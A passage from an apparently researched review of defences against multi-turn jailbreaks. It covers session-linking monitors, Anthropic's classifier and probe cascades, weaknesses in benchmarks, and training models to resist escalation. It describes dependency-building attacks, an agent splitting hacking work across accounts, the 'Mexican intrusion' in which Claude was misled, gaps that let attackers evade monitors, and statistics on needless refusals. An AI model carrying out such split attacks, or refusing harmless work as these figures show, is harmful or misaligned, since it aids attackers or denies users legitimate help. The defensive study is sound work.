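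Also in 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lightweight monitor that follows a user's requests through a session and judges them as a sequence. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor of this type that read a fixed window of recent requests. It detected a fairly high share of attacks, but its false positive rate was above 10%. The test may understate how well the original monitor works, because the original was designed for one continuous session and the test traffic had no user or session labels.

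TwinGate is built for unlabelled traffic. It stores two records of every request, one of its literal meaning and one of its likely purpose. A newly trained encoder produces the second record and places pieces of the same harmful task close together, even if they look unrelated. If a new request nearly repeats an old one, TwinGate reuses the old decision. Otherwise, it blocks the new request if its purpose closely matches that of any earlier request.

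TwinGate caught 77% of the harmful tasks in one test, first blocking a request at position 2.65 on average. A task counted as caught if TwinGate blocked any request in it, however late. The false positive rate was under 0.2% per request, so a legitimate user who sends 20 requests could have up to about a 4% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

AI agents give a monitor more evidence because they take many steps. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), one model split hacking tasks among other agents working under separate accounts. The monitor grouped similar activity from different accounts and sent any group that looked suspicious enough to a language model for review. The researchers mixed the attacks into 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic and compared this monitor with one that read each conversation separately.

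| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 times | Linked accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 times | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 times | Linked accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

The monitor's advantage came partly from speed. With the larger amount of harmless traffic and a looser threshold, 99% of attacks had either triggered an alarm or ended within about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the standard monitor. Stopping a long break-in after 25 steps may prevent the worst of it, but an alarm that late would not protect a secret that an assistant reveals in its second reply.

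In a two-month exercise in which six people attacked the study's monitor, it caught all 29 sessions where they split up a task within a single conversation. This is the study's most relevant result for dependency-building. Attacks that stay in one session may be much easier to detect than those spread over several, although the sample is small and the tasks were all computer break-ins. The monitor also flagged more requests as a conversation grew to a few thousand tokens, but further growth didn't help.

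### Anthropic's production classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier didn't see the input, so it could miss a harmful reply such as "yes, the third one", which looks harmless without the list it refers to.

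*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which Anthropic calls an exchange classifier. It judges the reply in the context of the conversation while the model is still writing it, so it can flag harmful content in the same turn and stop the reply partway through.

The first exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. To reduce this, the team added a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the protected model's own activations. The model has already computed these to write its reply, so the probe costs almost nothing. It checks all the traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

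z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The two work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. During training, the team averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word wouldn't look like harm. They also adjusted the training so that the probe could treat the harmless opening of a reply as harmless, even if the reply later became dangerous.

| System | Cost compared with the previous generation | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
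|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Its refusal rate, measured on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers.

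The evidence is much stronger on cost than on security. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about four, so the improvement could be partly luck. The version of Claude, the bounties and the questions also changed between rounds.

The testers counted a weakness as serious only if one method got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is a sensible way to look for attacks that work on almost any question. But it wouldn't count a dependency-building attack that extracted only one dangerous answer, and the results pool every method the testers tried, so they don't show how well the system handles escalation in particular.

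The 0.05% includes any real attacks the system refused, so it isn't a false positive rate. It is also an average over all of Claude's users, most of whom presumably never ask about dangerous chemistry or biology. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the comparison classifiers did. Researchers in those fields may therefore see a higher refusal rate than the average.

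### Problems with the test sets

Most test sets contain far more attacks than real traffic does. In the Zscaler test, 42% of the conversations were attacks, and 95.9% of the detector's alarms were real. If only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, about 3% of its alarms would be real, assuming the same detection and false positive rates. An operator couldn't safely let it block users automatically in that case, though this doesn't make it worse than other detectors.

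The attacks and the harmless conversations also tend to come from different sources. If a program writes the attacks and ordinary people write the harmless conversations, a detector can score well by learning the program's style. Sun and colleagues reduced this risk by using the same three models to split up both harmful and harmless tasks. However, they discarded harmless requests that a safety classifier flagged, which removed many of the cases most likely to cause false alarms.

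Attacks written by people avoid the problem of a program's style, but testing with them can create a different one. The experiments in *Conf-Guard* combined human-written attacks with WildChat conversations. The attack data contained only the users' messages, so the researchers had a model write new replies. The users had written their later messages in response to a different model's replies, which matters particularly for dependency-building, where each request is supposed to build on the reply before it.

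In the Zscaler training data, a conversation counts as a jailbreak only if the assistant produced harmful content, so one in which an attacker escalates for ten turns and gets nothing would be labelled safe. This is reasonable if the aim is to find harm that has already happened, but it teaches the detector little about escalation itself, and an early warning has to come before any harmful output. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that monitors detect harmful requests less reliably when the model would answer them, so a high overall detection rate can overstate the protection they add.

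**Supplied material.** None of the headline results separates out attacks in which the user provides a draft or partial answer. The human-written attacks that Sheta and colleagues used include a similar category, "Echoing" of harmful statements, but it contains only three of the 537 conversations, too few to analyse. There were enough attacks that hid their purpose across a series of harmless-looking turns (109) to analyse, and GradSafe's best AUC on them was 0.80.

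**Honest experts.** The Zscaler team's test set includes harmless conversations that grow steadily more complex, as an expert's might, but a model wrote them, and the 2.8% false positive rate combines them with ordinary chats. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues drew their harmless traffic from coding and web-browsing agents, which mostly do everyday work, not security research. The 2025 benchmark comes closest to a fair test because its harmless questions cover the same dangerous subjects as the harmful ones, but they are pieces of exam questions, not messages from a chemist or security engineer working on a problem. A better test would recruit such experts, record their conversations as they work, and report the false positive rate for them alone.

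## Responding to suspected escalation and training models to resist it

When attacks are rare, most of a monitor's alarms are false. It therefore makes sense for the provider to respond to a weak alarm with a mild measure, such as a second check, and to close an account only after a person has reviewed the case.

### Two ways to judge the latest request

Suppose a user of the cooking contest's assistant triggers the alarm by asking how much of each ingredient would serve four people. The provider can judge that message on its own, which is the pretext stripping described earlier, or it can judge what the whole conversation will have revealed once the assistant answers.

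The message passes when judged alone because it doesn't name a sauce. The second check catches it because the corrected list and the quantities together make up the secret recipe.

Now suppose another user spends four turns explaining that the organisers are printing last year's winning recipe in a booklet and want her to proofread it. She then asks for the recipe by name. The first check catches this easily, because removing the story leaves only a request for the secret. The second check is less reliable, because the assistant has revealed nothing so far and a judge that reads the whole conversation also reads the story and may be misled by it. A monitor that compares each reply with the recipe would still catch her, but that only works when the content is off limits to everybody. Whether to answer a computer security question can depend on who is asking and why, so the story could determine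 the judge's verdict.

The conversation history contains both the user's claims about permission and the information the assistant has disclosed, so stripping it removes both. A provider could run both checks and act if either one flags a problem, though this would cause more false alarms. It could also build a single check that keeps the assistant's disclosures and leaves out the user's claims about permission.

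### Less detail, proof of identity or no answer

The assistant could also answer in less detail, such as by explaining why salty ingredients deepen a tomato sauce without naming any. Jordan took 265 requests that models had refused, all for something usable such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. The models always complied with 263 of the rewritten requests. An honest user still gets much of the benefit from a less detailed answer, but a dependency-building attacker is collecting partial answers, so the provider has to judge even a short answer in light of everything the assistant has already disclosed. However, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's replies tended to be longer and more detailed than is desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

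A provider can also pass the question to a weaker model. At its release, Claude Fable 5 handed a very broad range of biology questions to Claude Opus 4.8, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. It still blocked work such as virology and toxicology, which can be used for good or harm. Switching models helps when the danger comes from the stronger model's ability, but it wouldn't protect the sauce recipe, which any model can copy from the system prompt.

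Asking for proof inside the conversation achieves little, because the user can reply with another claim that the assistant can't check. In the Mexican intrusion, Claude asked for verification and the attacker responded with a manual. Verification works better outside the chat. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tightening restrictions instead, by training GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more kinds of dual-use request from users with a high-risk flag.

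Ending the session removes the context the attacker has built up, since the next session starts with an empty history. But the attacker can paste the corrected list into the new session and continue. The provider has to review the account to notice this.

### What these responses cost honest users

When an assistant won't discuss quantities, a professional cook loses a few minutes, but a refusal can do much more harm to someone responding to a security breach. In his post *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program exempts approved users from some restrictions. As he understood the reports, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had not obtained the exemption and was trying to respond to a breach with the ordinary commercial version of Claude. He blames Hugging Face for this. The case also suggests that even a well-known company may not have its proof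 ready when it needs it.

People working alone are probably worse off than those in organisations. Anthropic's announcement offers the verification programmes to organisations, so a freelance security researcher may know as much as somebody at a large firm and still get the more restricted model. Risk flags could widen the gap, because experts ask the kinds of questions that set off alarms. If those alarms count towards a high-risk flag, the people who most need detailed answers will get the stricter refusals.

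Reviewing accounts also requires storing conversations and letting a person or another model read them. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5 users had to allow Anthropic to retain their data for 30 days. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work for customers. That monitoring checks for misbehavior by the model, not the user, but it still processes what the user writes.

If a provider deleted everything after 30 days, it could link sessions less than 30 days apart but would miss an attacker who waited five weeks between questions. Keeping records longer would catch more of these attackers, but it would also leave more unpublished research and personal questions for a thief or a careless reviewer to find. A monitor that only needs one session can delete the text soon after the session ends, so most of the privacy risk comes from linking sessions.

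### Does an early refusal protect the rest of the conversation?

If a provider lets the conversation continue after a refusal, the refusal stays in the history, where it may make the model more careful. A result in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) seems to support this. A language model attacked six other models in five-turn conversations in seven languages, and an attack counted as successful if any reply was unsafe. Attacks succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations. In the 29% of conversations that began with a refusal, they succeeded only 6.6% of the time.

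The 54.7% average covers all the conversations, including those that began with a refusal. Attacks must therefore have succeeded in about 74% of the others, so the gap between the two groups is wider than the published one.

However, the comparison is observational, because the researchers did not control which conversations began with a refusal. Whatever made the model refuse at the first turn, such as a blatant request, could also have made the later turns fail. Models refused 11.6% of the openings that experienced testers had written for the study, but 49.2% of those from a public benchmark of more direct questions. In English, attacks succeeded 44.7% of the time when they started from the testers' openings and 33.0% of the time when they started from the benchmark's. Singhania and colleagues add that developers may have tuned their models on the benchmark.

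The models also differ in how cautious they are. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43.9% of openings and gave in to 40.6% of attacks overall, while Command R+ refused 18.7% and gave in to 53.0%. More of the conversations that begin with a refusal come from cautious models, which would probably resist more attacks later even if someone deleted that refusal.

Part of the gap comes from the counting rule. A complete refusal can't count as unsafe, so an attack that meets one at the first turn can only succeed from the second turn onwards, while other attacks can succeed immediately. In English, 23.6% of conversations were already unsafe at the first turn, more than half of the 40.9% that were unsafe by the fifth.

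To show that the refusal itself matters, researchers have to add one to some conversations and keep everything else the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this, and their results suggest that an early refusal offers some protection, though the 54.7% and 6.6% figures don't measure how much. The protection may also depend on the model and the request, since four Claude models in Jordan's experiment complied more often with a small request after refusing a larger one. The protection lasts only while the refusal stays in the conversation history. The attacking model in the multilingual study kept refusals in the history, whereas Foot-In-The-Door deletes them.

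### Training on multi-turn attacks

Providers can also train the model to resist escalation. Safety training acts mostly on the first few words of a reply, so *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to begin each turn by writing a short assessment of what the user wants, followed by a decision to comply or refuse, before it writes its reply.

Half of the training conversations were attacks of five kinds, including Crescendo, Foot-In-The-Door and the "Echoing" of harmful statements, so some contained supplied material. The other half were ordinary conversations of similar length. The training rewarded the model only for its last turn, which in an attack is the reply to the real request. In one version, a simple rule checked whether the model chose "refuse" in an attack and "comply" in an ordinary conversation. In the other, a separate classifier judged the reply, and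 the model could also choose to redirect the user to something safe.

The researchers trained several rival methods on the same data, which makes the comparison unusually fair. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version of the model | Safe replies, five attack sets | Safe replies, human-written attacks | Needless refusals (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
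| Instructions to assess and decide, no training | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of safe dialogue | 75.9% | 55.1% | 14.0% |
| X-Boundary, which changes internal representations | 86.3% | 52.0% | 16.8% |
| Trained with the rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Trained with the classifier | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% |

With the rule, the model's rate of unsafe replies to attacks fell from about 40% to 10%, but its refusal rate on harmless requests doubled. On XSB, a second test of needless refusals, the rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4%. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, with safe replies rising from 46.1% to 93.4% and needless refusals on XSTest from 7.2% to 26.4%. Ma and colleagues call the increase in needless refusals modest, which understates it, since one model refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB.

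Changing the mix of training conversations didn't remove the trade-off. Training on more attacks made the model better at resisting human testers but much more likely to refuse needlessly. Training on more ordinary conversations reduced those refusals only slightly.

The decision mattered more than the assessment before it. When the researchers kept the assessment but removed the decision, the trained model did worse against human-written attacks than the original model. A model can apparently describe a user's intentions and then respond without taking them into account. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less, but it increased needless refusals.

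The test attacks were scripted and couldn't adapt to the trained model's replies, so a real attacker would probably succeed more than 10% of the time. The needless-refusal figures are also incomplete. XSTest consists of single prompts, and the harmless training conversations came from a general chat collection, so neither measures how often the trained model would refuse to help a cook who pastes in a draft and works through it. That rate could be higher than 20%, because the training teaches the model to refuse at the end of an escalating conversation.

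Some methods avoid multi-turn training data. The method in *TRACE* trains on pairs of replies to single requests and uses multi-turn attacks only for testing. This makes the training data easier to collect, but *TRACE* also notes that safety training often leads models to refuse harmless requests.

### What recent system cards report

Developers report a new model's safety tests in a system card. Anthropic's recent cards describe little change in multi-turn tests. Claude Opus 5's behavior was in line with Opus 4.8's, and Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable to Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. OpenAI, by contrast, describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" against jailbreaks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and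 says that this also holds in longer interactions. Both companies released newer flagship models in November 2026.

We can't use these results to rank the two companies, because each company compares a model with its own predecessor on its own tests. A model described as "in line with Opus 4.8" could be more or less robust than one described as "significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol". Comparisons within one company are safer, but tests and reporting can change between models. Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Sonnet 5 to keep up with new kinds of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed jailbreak prompts and multi-turn attacks, while its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has a jailbreak section but no separate multi-turn section.

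Test results also depend on which safeguards are switched on. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the developer interface without a system prompt. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a more extreme case. With OpenAI's separate biology classifiers disabled, an early version of the model rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would not have noticed this serious weakness, but testing the model alone would have revealed it.

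Outside researchers can test the same attack on models from different companies. The automated attack that Wei and colleagues tested, for example, succeeded more than three times as often against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as against GPT-5.6 Luna. Outside tests also show that a model described as "more robust" can still be vulnerable. The attacker that Feng and colleagues trained against GPT-6 Astra succeeded on more than a third of requests.

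### Using material without treating it as permission

Training a model to be warier, or having a provider impose restrictions sooner, applies more caution to everything the user says. Lasnier and colleagues warn that an assistant that rejects unverified information indiscriminately may fail at legitimate tasks. An alternative is to set trust separately for each source. In the cooking contest, the assistant would take its rules about the secret recipe only from the organisers' system prompt, but would still work with the user's list.

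Sorting by source isn't quite enough, because one message can contain both a draft and a claim about permission. A user might paste in a list and add that the organisers have agreed to share the recipe. The assistant can reasonably trust the list, since a mistake there would only spoil her sauce, but believing the claim about the organisers would change what the assistant may reveal. Similarly, in the Mexican intrusion, Claude could have used the manual as a reference on penetration testing without adopting its instructions about deleting records.

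OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines partly contradicted this view, since they let a model transform some restricted content because the user had supplied it. That is easier to defend for a translation, which gives the user few new facts, than for a correction. If the assistant corrects the user's ingredient list by replacing the cream with anchovy, it has disclosed a secret ingredient, even though the user wrote the rest of the list.

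Under this rule, the assistant would still help the honest cook with timing, texture and technique, but it wouldn't confirm or correct her ingredients. However much of her own code a security engineer pastes in, it doesn't prove that she is allowed to attack the system it runs on. The proof has to come from a verified account, which some honest engineers won't have.
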